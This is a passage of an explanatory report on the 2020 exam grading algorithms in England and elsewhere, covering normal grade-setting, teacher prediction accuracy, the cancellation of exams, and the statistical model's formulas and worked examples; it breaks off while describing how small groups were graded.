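# The 2020 exam grading algorithms and their lessons for AI in public decisions

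## How exam grades were set before 2020

In spring 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic closed schools across much of the world, and the exams that decide who goes on to university did not take place in the United Kingdom, in Ireland or in schools that teach the International Baccalaureate. The authorities instead used statistical models to set or adjust students' grades. Protests led England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to withdraw their models within days of publishing results that August. The International Baccalaureate revised its model. Ireland's government changed its model before using it and later had to defend it in court.

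The models were simple statistics, although they became known as "algorithms" and the episode now comes up often in arguments about AI in government. They did not use machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from many examples. People chose every step: averages of past results, tables linking one exam to a later one, and a rule for assigning grades down a ranked list. Exam boards had used some of this arithmetic for years, but for a narrower purpose.

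### The qualifications and what hangs on them

Pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take GCSEs (General Certificates of Secondary Education) at about 16, often in eight or nine subjects. Those who stay on an academic route usually take three A levels (Advanced Levels) at 18. GCSE grades in England run from 9 down to 1, and A level grades from A* down to E, with U for "ungraded". In 2019 students in England received over 5 million GCSE results and over 700,000 A level results, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a technical report by Ofqual, England's exam regulator. A long reform had just made these courses "linear", with all the exams at the end. The AS level, an exam taken at 17, no longer counted towards the A level, and few students still took it. So when the 2020 exams were cancelled, most students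 had no earlier official result in the subject.

Scottish students take Highers, typically at 17, and some go on to Advanced Highers. Most of these courses combine coursework with an end-of-year exam. Grades run from A to D, and a student who scores below 40% gets no award, according to the SQA (the Scottish Qualifications Authority, since replaced by Qualifications Scotland). Irish students take the Leaving Certificate at the end of secondary school, most of them in about seven subjects at higher or ordinary level. Schools in many countries teach the International Baccalaureate (IB) Diploma, a two-year programme. Its students take six subjects, each worth up to 7 points, and can earn 3 more points for an extended essay and a course on the theory of knowledge. Few British students take it. UCAS (2019), the UK's university admissions service, counted 2,495 British 18-year-olds applying with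 it that year, compared with 163,095 applying with A levels alone.

British students apply to university before they have their results. Their schools send in predicted grades, typically in December or January, about six months before the exams (UCAS, 2016). A university that wants the student then usually makes a conditional offer, such as AAA at A level or BBBB in Highers. The student picks one offer as a firm choice and can hold a second, normally easier one as insurance. Anyone who misses both can look for a course with spare places through Clearing (UCAS, *Making the right decision*). Universities accept some students who narrowly miss their offers, but a student can lose a place by a single grade when results come out in August. Irish universities instead wait for the results, convert them into points and fill most courses from the top of the points list, so one student's higher grade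 can move another down the list.

### From a mark to a grade

Four exam boards write, mark and award GCSEs and A levels in England, following rules made by Ofqual, which Parliament set up in 2010. Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, set out its legal duties in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The two of its six objectives most relevant here are to secure the standard of qualifications, so that a grade indicates a consistent level of attainment from year to year, and to promote public confidence in them. Bauckham compares the standard to the height of a hurdle, which Ofqual must keep the same even if better teaching gets more students over it. He acknowledges that the two objectives sometimes conflict, when maintaining the standard leads to results "that the public finds unpalatable", and he sees Ofqual's role then as explaining those results. Ofqual must also consider any government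 policy that the education secretary specifies in a formal direction.

In a normal summer, trained examiners, many of them working or retired teachers, mark the scripts against a written scheme while the exam boards check that the marking is consistent. After marking, the boards set grade boundaries, the number of marks that each grade requires. The boundaries change with the difficulty of the paper, so a harder paper has lower ones.

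Marks alone don't show whether an exam was harder than the previous year's. If the average mark in A level chemistry drops by five, the paper may have been tougher or the students weaker. Senior examiners compare scripts from the two years, but judging equal quality across different questions is difficult. The exam boards therefore also use prior attainment, meaning the same students' results in earlier national exams: GCSEs for an A level cohort, and tests at the end of primary school for a GCSE cohort.

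The method, as Ofqual lays it out, starts from a past reference year. For each A level subject, analysts sort that year's students into ten equal groups by average GCSE grade and record what share of each group reached each A level grade. They then apply those shares to the current students:

$$P_g = \sum_{d=1}^{10} w_d \, p_{d,g}$$

Here $p_{d,g}$ is the share of group $d$ that reached grade $g$ or better in the reference year, $w_d$ is the share of this year's students placed in that group by their GCSEs, and $P_g$ is the predicted share of the whole cohort at grade $g$ or better. In Ofqual's made-up example, 70% of the top group got an A*, and the figure falls by five percentage points per group to 25% at the bottom. A cohort spread evenly over the groups would have a prediction of 47.5% at A*. If a tenth of the cohort were in the top group instead of the bottom one, the prediction would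 rise to 52%. The boards would then look for an A* boundary near the mark that 52% of students reached.

Examiners read scripts around the suggested boundary and could move it, but a board whose results differed from the predictions by more than a set tolerance had to justify itself to Ofqual. For A levels, the predictions guided only the A*, A and E boundaries, and boards set the others by simple spacing. Predictions are unreliable for small groups, such as an average A level class, so Ofqual used them to check awards only where a board had more than 500 students with known prior results.

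The method also misses real improvements in teaching, because it assumes that students with given GCSEs will do as well at A level as their predecessors did. Ofqual partly remedies this for GCSE English and maths with the National Reference Test, which samples pupils at just over 300 schools each year to see whether national performance has changed. In 2026 Ofqual told the exam boards to take the test's results into account when setting some maths grade boundaries.

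Ofqual (2026) denies that this was a quota, saying that no fixed share of students gets each grade and that top grades are not capped. That is formally right, since evidence could override a prediction. But for the first two years of each reformed GCSE and A level, the predictions came close to determining how many students nationally would get an A. Results tend to dip when a qualification is new and teachers have few past papers to work from, so Ofqual told the boards to meet the predictions as closely as possible in those years unless they had compelling evidence against them.

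Before 2020, exam boards used the cohort's GCSE results to help set A level grade boundaries. A candidate's own GCSE results counted towards the cohort total and had no other effect on their A level grade. The boundaries were the same for everyone who sat the paper, whichever school they came from, and each student's grade depended on the marks on their own script. A student at a school that had never had an A* could get one by scoring enough marks.

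Scotland set grades in a similar way but relied more on discussion in meetings. Tes' *SQA grade boundaries* (2025) explains that half marks are expected to earn a C, and that boundaries shift when a paper is too easy or too hard. According to the SQA, a panel for each subject, including a statistician and practising teachers, considers how the paper performed, what the markers thought of it and what grades schools had estimated for their candidates. English boards had also collected such estimates in the past, but no longer did so routinely by 2020.

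### How well teachers predicted grades

When there were no scripts to mark, teachers' judgement was the obvious substitute, and researchers had been comparing it with exam results for decades. Ofqual summarised their findings as roughly half of teachers' estimates being right, a third too high and a sixth too low. The correlation between estimated and actual grades, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, was between 0.76 and 0.85 in recent studies and commonly between 0.45 and 0.79 in studies up to 1997.

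About half of predicted A level grades were correct, but university offers usually depend on three grades. If each prediction had an even chance of being correct and the errors were independent, all three would be correct for only one student in eight. In *Equality impact assessment*, a literature review for Ofqual, Lee and Walter (2020) found exact accuracy of 42% to 52% for single A level grades but only about 16% for the points total over a student's best three. According to UCAS figures for 2019, 21% of accepted 18-year-olds met or beat their predictions, 43.2% fell short by three grades or more in total, and predictions were on average 2.35 grades too high across three subjects. The gap was larger for students with weaker results. Predictions were 0.88 of a grade too high for students who achieved AAA and 4.93 grades too high for those who achieved DDD.

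Teachers' wish to help students win offers can't fully explain these generous predictions, because the estimates that schools gave exam boards for setting grade boundaries also tended to be too high. Lee and Walter review a study of GCSE forecasts to the board OCR in 2014, in which 43% were exactly right, 42% were too high and 14% were too low. Optimism was strongest where a grade carried consequences. Ofqual cites GCSE English in 2011, when a C was the grade that mattered to students and for school league tables. Teachers' estimates put 77% of 332,300 students at C or above, but 65% achieved this, a difference of about 40,000 students.

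The errors also varied between groups of students. Teachers over-predicted the grades of disadvantaged students more often than those of others, apparently mostly because they over-predict lower attainers in general. But among high attainers, disadvantaged students were slightly more likely than others to get a prediction that was too low. Lee and Walter describe the effects of ethnicity and disadvantage as probably real but not properly estimated.

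*Grade expectations: how well can past performance predict future grades?* reports machine learning models that used pupils' prior attainment to predict their A level results. The models improved on teachers' predictions, but substantial inaccuracies remained, and they under-predicted high achievers in state schools. Much of the difficulty probably comes from trying to predict how a teenager will do in an exam months later.

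To address teachers' optimism, Ofqual relied on a distinction between absolute accuracy, which is getting the grade right, and relative accuracy, which is getting the order of students right. In its example, a teacher predicts one student at each grade from A* to E in an imaginary class of six. Each student finishes one grade lower, from the predicted A* who gets an A to the predicted E who is ungraded, so the teacher has the order right even though every predicted grade is wrong.

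The teacher has every grade wrong, so absolute accuracy is zero, but the students are in the right order. Anyone who knew how generous this teacher was could lower each estimate by one grade and get all six right. In a real class, a correction may need to move only some of the students on a given grade, and a ranking shows which ones. Ofqual also pointed to psychological research suggesting that people compare two concrete things, such as two students they teach, more reliably than they compare one thing with an abstract standard such as "grade B work".

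This argument was reasonable, but the evidence for it was thinner than it might appear. A correlation of 0.8 is high, but if estimates and results both followed a bell curve, about one pair of students in five would still be in the wrong order. Within individual schools, the correlations varied by subject. In one older study that Lee and Walter cite, three quarters of the correlations in A level biology, English and French were above 0.75, while in sociology 72% were below it. Lee and Walter also found no research that directly examined bias in how teachers rank students. They argued that a teacher who over- or under-rates one of two equally able students will probably misplace that student in a ranking as well.

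### How reliable ordinary marking was

Exam grades also contain error, which Ofqual later compared with the accuracy of its 2020 model. *Marking consistency metrics*, a study for Ofqual by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, gives the most detailed figures, using data from summer 2017. During live marking, exam boards give each examiner some answers that a senior examiner has already marked, without saying which ones they are. The senior examiner's mark counts as the "definitive" one. The researchers used about 16.4 million comparisons between examiners' marks and definitive marks to measure how far examiners typically strayed on each question.

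They then combined the errors on individual questions to find the error in the total mark. Independent errors partly cancel, so the spread of the total is the square root of the summed squares. Four questions with a typical error of one mark each therefore give a total error of about two marks rather than four. Finally, they estimated how often an error of that size would move a script across a grade boundary. The chance of a student getting the definitive grade was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The chance of getting within one grade of it was above 0.95 for every qualification.

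Two examiners can reasonably differ over an essay, but the measure behind these figures treats only one of them as correct, which makes marking look worse than it is. Some examiners may have remembered a pre-marked answer, which would have the opposite effect. The study also covers only marking, so it doesn't capture the bad luck of a student whose weakest topic happened to come up.

Ofqual has been inconsistent in how it describes the reliability of grades to the public. In 2019 it stated that "more than one grade could well be a legitimate reflection" of a student's performance. Glenys Stacey, its acting chief regulator, told the House of Commons Education Committee in September 2020 that grades "are reliable to one grade either way". In 2023 Jo Saxton, then chief regulator, told a House of Lords committee that grades "can be relied on". The campaigner Dennis Sherwood quoted these remarks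 together in an open letter, *Dear Ofqual* (Sherwood, 2023), and asked which was true.

Appeals data don't show how many grades are wrong. Sherwood (2025) reports in *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors* that students or schools challenged 4.6% of grades after the summer 2025 exams, and the exam boards changed 24.1% of those, or 1.1% of all grades awarded. He suspects many more errors among the grades nobody challenged. There must be some, but the challenged scripts aren't a random sample, because a student two marks below a boundary has far more reason to ask for a review than one in the middle of a grade.

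Michelle Meadows, then Ofqual's research director, told the House of Commons Education Committee that she had taken "some comfort" from the marking figures, because the model's accuracy was very similar. The two kinds of error are different, though the comparison of error rates may be fair. The marking study measures disagreement between two people who have read the same answer. A student who doubts an exam result can ask someone to read the answer again, which was impossible in 2020 because there were no answers to read.

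## Cancelling the exams and setting the aim, March to May 2020

Neither the Department for Education nor Ofqual began 2020 with a plan for cancelling a whole summer of exams. Their contingency plans covered a flooded school, a leaked paper or a sick student, who could usually still get a grade after sitting at least 25% of the assessment. These plans did not help if nobody sat any exams. Two witness statements give the fullest accounts of what happened next. *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (Oldroyd, 2025) reconstructs events from the department's records, because Oldroyd joined only in 2021. The account for Ofqual is the evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry by Bauckham, who was a member of Ofqual's board in 2020.

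### The options in March

Ofqual's first choice was to hold the exams in May and June as planned, with spare papers in some subjects for students who fell ill. The department's officials recommended the same on 16 March. Nick Gibb, the schools minister, wanted schools to open for exams even if they closed for everything else. Within a day, holding the exams looked unrealistic. Lesley Davies, another Ofqual board member, pointed out that running an exam could take most of a college's staff, and many were already absent. Bauckham worried that grades would mean different things for students who had sat all, some or none of their papers. Officials also doubted that the government could close schools and still have about a million students travelling to exam halls.

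The Department of Health preferred to delay the exams until September, and Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, seemed to favour this too. His officials' advice opened with the arguments against a delay. They had no evidence that infections would be lower in September than in June. Months of studying at home could put disadvantaged students further behind, and autumn exams would take teaching time from the following school year. Universities strongly preferred to keep their start dates and rely on teachers' assessments. On 17 March, ministers dropped the idea of delaying the exams.

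Ofqual had also suggested replacing official grades with a leaving certificate, issued by schools, that gave teachers' estimates and a short commentary. Nobody would use the estimates to judge schools, so teachers might have less reason to inflate them. Ofqual officials thought the certificate might "command more public confidence and be less open to challenge" than adjusted grades. Universities would have known that the estimates were teachers' opinions, but would have had to work out for themselves which schools had estimated generously. The certificate appeared in the first draft of the department's advice but not among the three main options that went to ministers.

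That left teachers' grades, either as they stood or with some adjustment. Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, did not think ministers or UCAS wanted to use unadjusted predictions. But the adjustment didn't have to be statistical. Ofqual's *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020) reports that some respondents to an April consultation wanted exam boards to ask schools for evidence when their grades looked surprising, and to check samples of work as they did for coursework. One academy chain argued that statistics could pick out an unusual set of grades but couldn't show whether the students were unusually good or the school had judged them wrongly.

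Ofqual had already decided that schools need not produce extra work to support their grades, partly because some students had no internet access or resources at home. That was a good reason not to set new assignments, but a weaker one for not looking at mock exams and coursework that schools already held. Checking these across the country in a few weeks, however, would have been a very large job.

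The government decided to cancel the exams within a few hours on 18 March. That morning, a meeting chaired by the prime minister agreed to close schools to most pupils but postponed the question of exams, although Williamson pressed for an answer. At 11.48 the Cabinet Office was still asking for a public message on exams that avoided "saying what the answer is". By 2.35 that afternoon Williamson had told Collier that the exams would not go ahead. Oldroyd reports that the department has found no document showing exactly how the government reached the decision between those times. The emergency committee, COBR, approved the cancellation at 4 pm, and Williamson announced it at about 5 pm. Wales had announced the same decision earlier that day, and Scotland and Northern Ireland followed on 19 March.

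The government had not consulted Ofqual about the announcement or decided what would replace the exams. Late on 19 March the prime minister agreed to a plan that Ofqual had outlined. For each subject, every centre (a school, college or other body that enters students for exams) would supply an estimated grade for each student and a rank order of its students from strongest to weakest. Exam boards would then adjust the estimates statistically, using students' prior attainment and the centre's past results. Ofqual later named the estimates centre assessment grades (CAGs) to make clear that they came from the whole centre, not from one teacher.

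### The direction of 31 March

On 20 March, before anyone had designed a grading method, the government announced that it would try to keep the distribution of grades similar to that in other years. Williamson (2020) made this formal policy on 31 March in *Direction under S 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act*. He told Ofqual to issue "calculated results" based on centres' judgements and other evidence, to standardise them across centres and to decide how exam boards would calculate the final grades. He also told it, as far as possible, to maintain standards and ensure that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years".

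Collier had advised the department that calculating grades would conflict with Ofqual's rules and statutory objectives, and officials then told Williamson that he would need to issue a direction. The direction did not bind Ofqual, but on 1 April its board decided to give it significant weight and follow it.

The direction left the choice of model open but largely determined what any model would have to achieve. For $N$ students in a subject, the target was roughly

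$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,G_i \ge g\,] \approx P_g \quad \text{for every grade } g,$$

where $G_i$ is the grade given to student $i$, the bracket counts 1 if that grade is $g$ or better and 0 if not, and $P_g$ is again the predicted share at $g$ or better. Suppose the expected figure is 26 A grades or better per 100 students, and centres submit 38. Any model that meets the target exactly must then leave 12 fewer students with an A. The designers can only choose which ones.

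The target also does not measure whether each student gets the right grade. If a student who would have earned an A gets a C, and one who would have earned a C gets an A, both grades are wrong but the distribution is unchanged. Williamson set no limit on how many students could get a wrong grade or how wrong it could be. He made no allowance for very small classes, or for an outstanding student at a school with poor past results. He acknowledged "other difficulties and risks" and left Ofqual and the exam boards to reduce them. Students unhappy with their grades could take an exam later, and appeals were to concern the data and the process.

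Officials already knew about these harms. On 17 March, two weeks before the direction, Ofqual sent the department the paper *Moderated teacher estimates*, which Bauckham describes in his evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. *Moderated teacher estimates* said it was "likely that some students will be unfairly disadvantaged by this approach", and others unfairly advantaged. It predicted that some groups would be too small to moderate fairly. It also predicted the accusation that Ofqual had ignored how well students were doing and "downgraded" them because of their own earlier scores and the previous year's results, which "might be difficult to defend publicly".

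### Who answered for what

Williamson was responsible for policy, including the aim of a steady distribution. Ofqual, which is independent of ministers and answers to Parliament, was responsible for designing a method to achieve that aim. The four exam boards (AQA, OCR, Pearson and WJEC Eduqas) would run the calculations and issue the grades. Heads of centres had to declare that their CAGs and rank orders were accurate.

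Ministers followed the work closely. According to Bauckham, it was understood in early April that Ofqual controlled the statistical model "with Ministerial feedback". Gibb met Ofqual weekly, and the department's officials commented on drafts and attended the weekly board that Ofqual chaired with the exam boards. But ministers did not formally approve Ofqual's publications. Oldroyd writes that the department was reassured by the panel of experts overseeing the model.

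This arrangement protected Ofqual's independence but left it unclear who should decide how much error in individual students' grades to accept in return for keeping the grade distribution steady. Williamson had set the target without an estimate of that error, and Ofqual could estimate it only after accepting the target. This made it harder to assign blame later in the year.

### The case for holding grades steady

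Suppose two schools have equally strong chemistry students. Teachers at one give an A only to students they are sure about, while teachers at the other give an A to anyone who might get one on a good day. If exam boards accept both sets of grades, students at the stricter school can lose university places to others who are no better, because their own teachers were careful.

The grades centres submitted that summer suggest that the problem was real. Ofqual found that they were higher than past research had led it to expect, and found no consistency in how centres had decided them. In an analysis that Oldroyd quotes, it reported that some centres whose students normally got grades from A* to E had submitted only A*s and As.

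The same argument applies between year groups. A 2020 certificate would look like any other, and its holder would compete with people who had taken exams in 2019 or would take them in 2021. Ofqual's expert advisers, meeting in early April, were particularly concerned about students a year younger, who had also lost teaching and would probably have to sit exams. If employers thought 2020 grades were inflated, the 2020 students would suffer too, including those who had earned their grades.

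Universities had made conditional offers expecting many applicants to miss the required grades. If far more students than usual met their offers, popular courses would run short of places. Besides grade inflation, officials worried that teachers might underestimate disadvantaged students and those from some ethnic minorities. In March this concerned them more than the statistical model did.

These are strong arguments. Accepting teachers' grades looks kind because the students who gain are easy to see, while a student who loses a place to someone with an inflated grade may never find out. But the arguments mostly count against uneven generosity, and a regulator could in principle make grades consistent between schools while allowing somewhat more high grades nationally. A paper for Ofqual's advisers considered this as a way to protect students who would otherwise get lower grades because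 the process was less reliable. It described the choice as finely balanced and favoured a method that would let Ofqual choose how generous to be. The advisers generally preferred to match earlier years' results, and by then the direction was already in place.

Ofqual had also suggested separating university and college admissions from issuing grades, so that less would depend on the grades. The government kept the two together and said students would get results that summer so that they could move on.

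France and the Netherlands also cancelled exams, and both relied on marks from schools without a model like England's. The Netherlands awarded diplomas on the results of school exams, which normally make up half of the final mark. France used marks from the school year, which juries reviewed, and its pass rate rose sharply. Both countries could accommodate higher results more easily because admission to most university courses depended less on the exact final grade than in England. Their schools also had more evidence of students' performance than English schools, where most A level students had no official result in the subject yet.

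### What the consultation asked

Collier replied to Williamson on 15 April. In the letter, Ofqual (2020) accepted the need to standardise grades and said it would have "due regard" to his wish for a similar distribution. Ofqual opened a two-week public consultation the same day, so respondents were commenting on how to carry out a policy ministers had already chosen.

Ofqual asked whether people agreed with five aims for standardisation. The aims were to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved, use a common approach, make the method easy to explain, protect students from systematic advantage or disadvantage, and choose a method that exam boards could deliver. They did not include keeping the distribution of grades similar to earlier years. Ofqual received 12,623 responses, and 89% of those who answered this question agreed with the aims.

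Only 45% of respondents who described themselves as a "teacher representative group or union" agreed with the aims (35 of 77), compared with 95% of teachers replying for themselves. The department later repeated the 45% figure, but it is weak evidence of what teachers' organisations thought. Ofqual had expected to hear from far fewer than 77 such bodies. It presumed that some of the replies came from individual members and warned that the data were "not sufficiently secure". On several other questions, more than 60 of the 77 gave the same answer, which suggests that many were using a shared template.

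Support fell when Ofqual asked about the method. It described two ways to standardise grades. Exam boards could accept a centre's grades unless the statistics clearly contradicted them, or they could work out a likely spread of grades from the centre's past results and its students' prior attainment, then assign those grades down the rank order. Ofqual proposed the second, because teachers seemed better at ranking students than at grading them and because it would hold every centre to a similar standard. Only 54% of respondents agreed that relying on past results was likely to be fairest, and 33% disagreed. Among students in year 11 or above, 41% were in favour and 50% against. These students had the most at stake but made up only about 7% of respondents.

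The 89% shows that people accepted the need for some common standard. April was arguably the right time to ask, since people may judge a rule more fairly before they know whether they will gain or lose by it, provided they know how it will affect people in general. But Ofqual was still testing models, and the public had no estimate of how many grades would be wrong, or by how much. Respondents could approve of giving students the grades they would have earned without accepting any particular risk of getting those grades wrong. One school fully endorsed the aims and added that achieving them would be "incredibly difficult".

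Ofqual adopted the aims and its preferred approach on 22 May. In its decisions, also titled *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020), it moved the aim of a simple, transparent method to the end of the list after respondents said that fair outcomes mattered more. It admitted that a highly statistical model could not reflect "individual students doing better or worse than would be predicted by the statistics", but still expected that giving CAGs more weight would be less fair to students overall, because standards would differ between centres.

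Ofqual said that students who believed the model had underestimated them could sit the autumn exams. The department's officials had already considered in March that these results would probably come too late for a student to start university that year, and that the student would have to wait until the following autumn.

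## How the English model calculated grades

Ofqual chose the Direct Centre Performance model to predict each centre's grades. Exam boards ran it separately for every subject at every centre, a total of 52,736 combinations at A level and 87,607 at GCSE. Ofqual described the steps in its technical report. Its *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020* (2020), which was binding on the boards, specified the data to use.

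The model's main assumption was that a centre's 2020 students would do as well in a subject as its recent students had, unless the 2020 students had stronger or weaker earlier results. It calculated how many of each grade the centre should get, then assigned those grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

### Predicting the spread of grades

The boards started with the centre's past results. For most A levels, they combined results from 2017, 2018 and 2019 and calculated the share of students who had achieved each grade or better. For GCSEs, they used two years of results if the reformed exam had started in 2017 or 2018, and one year if it had started in 2019. They used grades as they stood after reviews and appeals, which slightly favoured the 2020 students because most such changes are upwards.

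A three-year average does not reflect whether a school is improving. Ofqual considered projecting trends forward but found few trends to project. In an earlier analysis of GCSE results, 90% of centres were stable, and only 0.8% had improved by more than the national change in both 2015 and 2016. That is a good reason not to project trends for every school, but students at an improving school got no credit for the improvement unless their own earlier results were also better.

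Next, the boards sorted past students into ten groups by prior attainment and built a national table of their grades in the subject, much like the one they use to set grade boundaries in a normal year. In Ofqual's A level example, 78.6% of the top group got at least an A, compared with 6.7% of the fifth group.

The boards applied this table to each centre twice, first to its past students and then to this year's. Nine past students in the top group, for instance, counted as 9 × 0.786, or about 7.1 expected grades of A or better. Adding up all ten groups gave the results that the centre would have had if its students had done exactly as well as similar students nationally. Few centres match the national pattern, so the boards used only the difference between the two predictions, and added it to the centre's real past results:

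$$S_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

- $S_k$ is the adjusted share, the proportion of this year's students due to get grade $k$ or better.
- $c_k$ is the proportion of the centre's past students who got grade $k$ or better.
- $p_k$ is the proportion that the national table predicts for those past students.
- $q_k$ is the proportion that the same table predicts for this year's students.
- $r$ is the match rate, the proportion of students whose earlier results the boards could find and use.

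The match rate differed between past and current students, and the boards used the lower figure as $r$. In Ofqual's example, they could match 96% of past students and 89% of current ones, so $r$ was 0.89. To count as matched at A level, a student had to be 18 and have at least three GCSEs on record. If $r$ was zero, the boards made no adjustment and the centre got the same spread of grades as in the past.

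Both predictions come from national data, which caused some confusion after results came out. If this year's students have the same GCSE profile as past students, $p_k$ and $q_k$ are equal, so a school whose students usually do better than the national table predicts keeps its good past results in full. FFT Education Datalab (2020), a team of education statisticians, argued too broadly that the adjustment would lower grades at such schools.

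The objection is valid when a school's intake changes. Suppose a school regularly takes students with weak GCSEs and gets them all through the A level. If it then takes more of them than usual, the formula subtracts passes at the national failure rate for such students, even though none of them fail at this school.

### A class of 20

The table uses a made-up A level class of 20 at a school where 60 students took the subject in the previous three years. Three of those 60 failed, so 95% got an E or better. This year's students have better GCSE grades than the earlier students, and $r$ is 0.9. The figures are cumulative, and the shares are percentages.

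| Grade or better | Past share, $c_k$ | Prediction for past students, $p_k$ | Prediction for this year, $q_k$ | Adjusted share, $S_k$ | Share of 20 students | Students after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.7 | 1.54 | 2 |
| A | 20 | 22 | 28 | 25.4 | 5.08 | 5 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 56 | 55.4 | 11.08 | 11 |
| C | 80 | 78 | 82 | 83.6 | 16.72 | 17 |
| D | 90 | 92 | 94 | 91.8 | 18.36 | 18 |
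| E | 95 | 98 | 98 | 95.0 | 19.00 | 19 |

At A*, for example, the adjusted share is 5 + 0.9 × (9 − 6) = 7.7%. A class of 20 can't have 1.54 students with an A*, so the boards needed a rounding rule. Ofqual's rule gives the student at rank $\rho$ in a class of $n$ the best grade $k$ for which

$$\frac{\rho - 0.5}{n} \le S_k.$$

The second student is at (2 − 0.5)/20, or 7.5%, which is just under 7.7%, so they get an A*. The third is at 12.5% and gets an A. In effect, the rule rounds the number of students at each grade or better to the nearest whole number. The class gets two A*s, three As, six Bs, six Cs, one D, one E and one U.

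The student the teachers ranked last gets the U, because that student is at 97.5%, outside the 95% due to pass. The calculation doesn't measure the quality of the student's work, so they get a U even if that work would have earned a comfortable D.

Better GCSEs wouldn't have helped either. Even if all 20 students had GCSEs so strong that the national table predicted no failures, the adjusted share at E would rise only to 95 + 0.9 × (100 − 98) = 96.8%. That is 19.36 students, which still rounds to 19, so the three failures among past students are enough to produce one this year.

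A school could get a U in a subject that nobody had failed in its past results. FFT Education Datalab examined a real class of 27 in a subject with no failures between 2017 and 2019. After the adjustment, the model predicted that 2.3% of the class would fail. That is 0.62 of a student, which rounds to one, so one student got a U. FFT Education Datalab called this "rather harsh". In general, the student ranked last fails once the predicted share of Us is equivalent to more than half a student, which is 2.5% in a class of 20 and 0.5% in a year group of 100.

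The opposite problem arose at the top of the class, where an outstanding student could miss out on an A*. If no student at the school had got an A* in three years, $c_k$ at A* would be zero, and the adjustment alone would have to reach 2.5% for the first-ranked student of 20 to get one. In Ofqual's example table, 36.1% of students in the top GCSE group got an A*, compared with 0.5% of the fifth group. Replacing one student from the fifth group with one from the top group would therefore raise the class's adjusted share by less than two percentage points, which is too little for an A*. Replacing two would raise it enough for one A*, which would go to the higher-ranked of the two new students.

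### Setting national boundaries

So far these were only notional grades. Thousands of separate predictions, each rounded to whole students, would not add up exactly to the national distribution that Ofqual wanted. The boards therefore needed a way to move some students up or down, and they did this by inventing a mark for each student:

$$X = 100\left(k + \frac{S_k - (\rho - 0.5)/n}{S_k - S_{k+1}}\right)$$

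Here $k$ is the student's notional grade as a number, from 0 for a U to 6 for an A*, and $S_{k+1}$ is the adjusted share at the next grade up, which is zero if the student's notional grade is an A*. Each grade covers 100 marks, so an A starts at 500 and an A* at 600. The fraction shows how far up their grade's 100 marks the student's rank puts them.

In the class of 20, the second student has a mark of about 603, just enough for an A*. The sixth, with a notional B, has 493, close to an A. These marks show how close each student came to being rounded into a different grade, but they contain no new evidence about either student.

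The boards then pooled the marks of matched students across the country and set each boundary where the share of students above it came closest to the national prediction. These boundaries applied to all students whom the boards graded this way. If the A* boundary rose from 600 to 605, the second student in the class would drop to an A. If the A boundary fell from 500 to 490, the sixth would move up to an A. The student with the U has a mark of 50, so the E boundary would have to fall from 100 to 50 for them to get an E.

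This may explain why the class of 27 got only one A*. The model's A* share for the class was 5.71%, or 1.54 students, which Ofqual's rule rounds to two. FFT Education Datalab thought the boards had rounded down, but a small rise in the national boundary would have had the same effect, because the second student would have been only just above 600.

In a normal year, examiners would have checked these boundaries against scripts, but in 2020 there were none. The boards skipped the national step for subjects with 500 or fewer matched students, because predictions for such small numbers are unreliable. In subjects with fewer than 100 students nationally, they awarded the CAGs without running the model.

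### What the teachers' judgements counted for

Teachers ranked their students within each grade. The boards combined these rankings into a single list, with all students with a CAG of A above all those with a B. Ofqual asked for rankings within grades partly because teachers' representatives said this was easier than ranking a whole year group.

The model depended heavily on teachers' rankings being right. Ofqual had considered predicting each student's grade from their own earlier results, but prior attainment and A level results are too weakly correlated, typically at 0.57 to 0.71. Ofqual also thought that overriding teachers' rankings in this way might be "akin to profiling". A student's GCSEs therefore affected the spread of grades for the whole class, but the ranking decided that student's place in it, so the student with the best GCSEs could raise the class's predicted grades and still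 be ranked last.

Ofqual promised not to change any ranking. It decided against correcting for possible teacher bias because it couldn't tell which schools' rankings were biased or by how much. A correction would also have meant moving students up or down based on their sex, ethnicity or background. A school that used two exam boards for one subject still had to rank all its students in one list, since it might have entered its stronger students with one of the boards.

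Except in small groups and a few special cases, a student's CAG mattered only by helping to fix their place in the school's rank order. It does not appear in the formula, the rounding rule or the invented marks. If the school with 20 students had submitted 20 A*s in the same order, every student would have got the same grade as before, including the student who got a U. Lowering every CAG by one grade would also have changed nothing.

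Ofqual did this deliberately, to stop generous schools from gaining over cautious ones. It considered giving CAGs some influence over the grades between the main boundaries, but found them too optimistic for this to work. As a result, teachers could rank their students but couldn't indicate how much better one was than another, or that this year's group was unusually good.

In most larger groups, the exam boards worked out a new grade without using the teacher's, but schools could easily have got the impression that the boards started from each teacher's grade and corrected it. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), dated 27 July, said that the boards were standardising grades "to ensure consistency of judgements between different schools and colleges". A chart on the website of one school, Alec Reed Academy, was more explicit. *Process for awarding GCSEs, AS and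 A levels summer 2020* summed up the boards' work as "If grades are generous, adjust grades down", and the reverse for severe ones.

Ofqual first published its requirements for exam boards on 7 July, after schools had submitted their grades, and added the details of the standardisation process in a later update. It had to collect the schools' data before it had settled on a method. It also needed CAGs for small groups, though one reader commented under FFT Education Datalab's analysis that perhaps Ofqual should have asked only for rankings, since asking for grades had given some teachers false expectations.

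### Small groups

Three years of results from a class of four are too few to predict anything. For such groups Ofqual turned to the CAGs, and it measured the size of a group with the harmonic mean of two numbers:

$$H = \frac{2\,n_{\text{now}}\,n_{\text{past}}}{n_{\text{now}} + n_{\text{past}}}$$

The number of students this year is $n_{\text{now}}$, and $n_{\text{past}}$ is the total over the past years that the model used. This average, $H$, stays close to the smaller of the two numbers and is never more than twice as large. A class of 20 at a school with only five past students has an $H$ of 8, because the small number of past results keeps the average low. A school offering a subject for the first time has an $H$ of zero.

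If $H$ was below 5, students got their CAGs. If it was above 15, the model alone decided. In between, the boards mixed the two:

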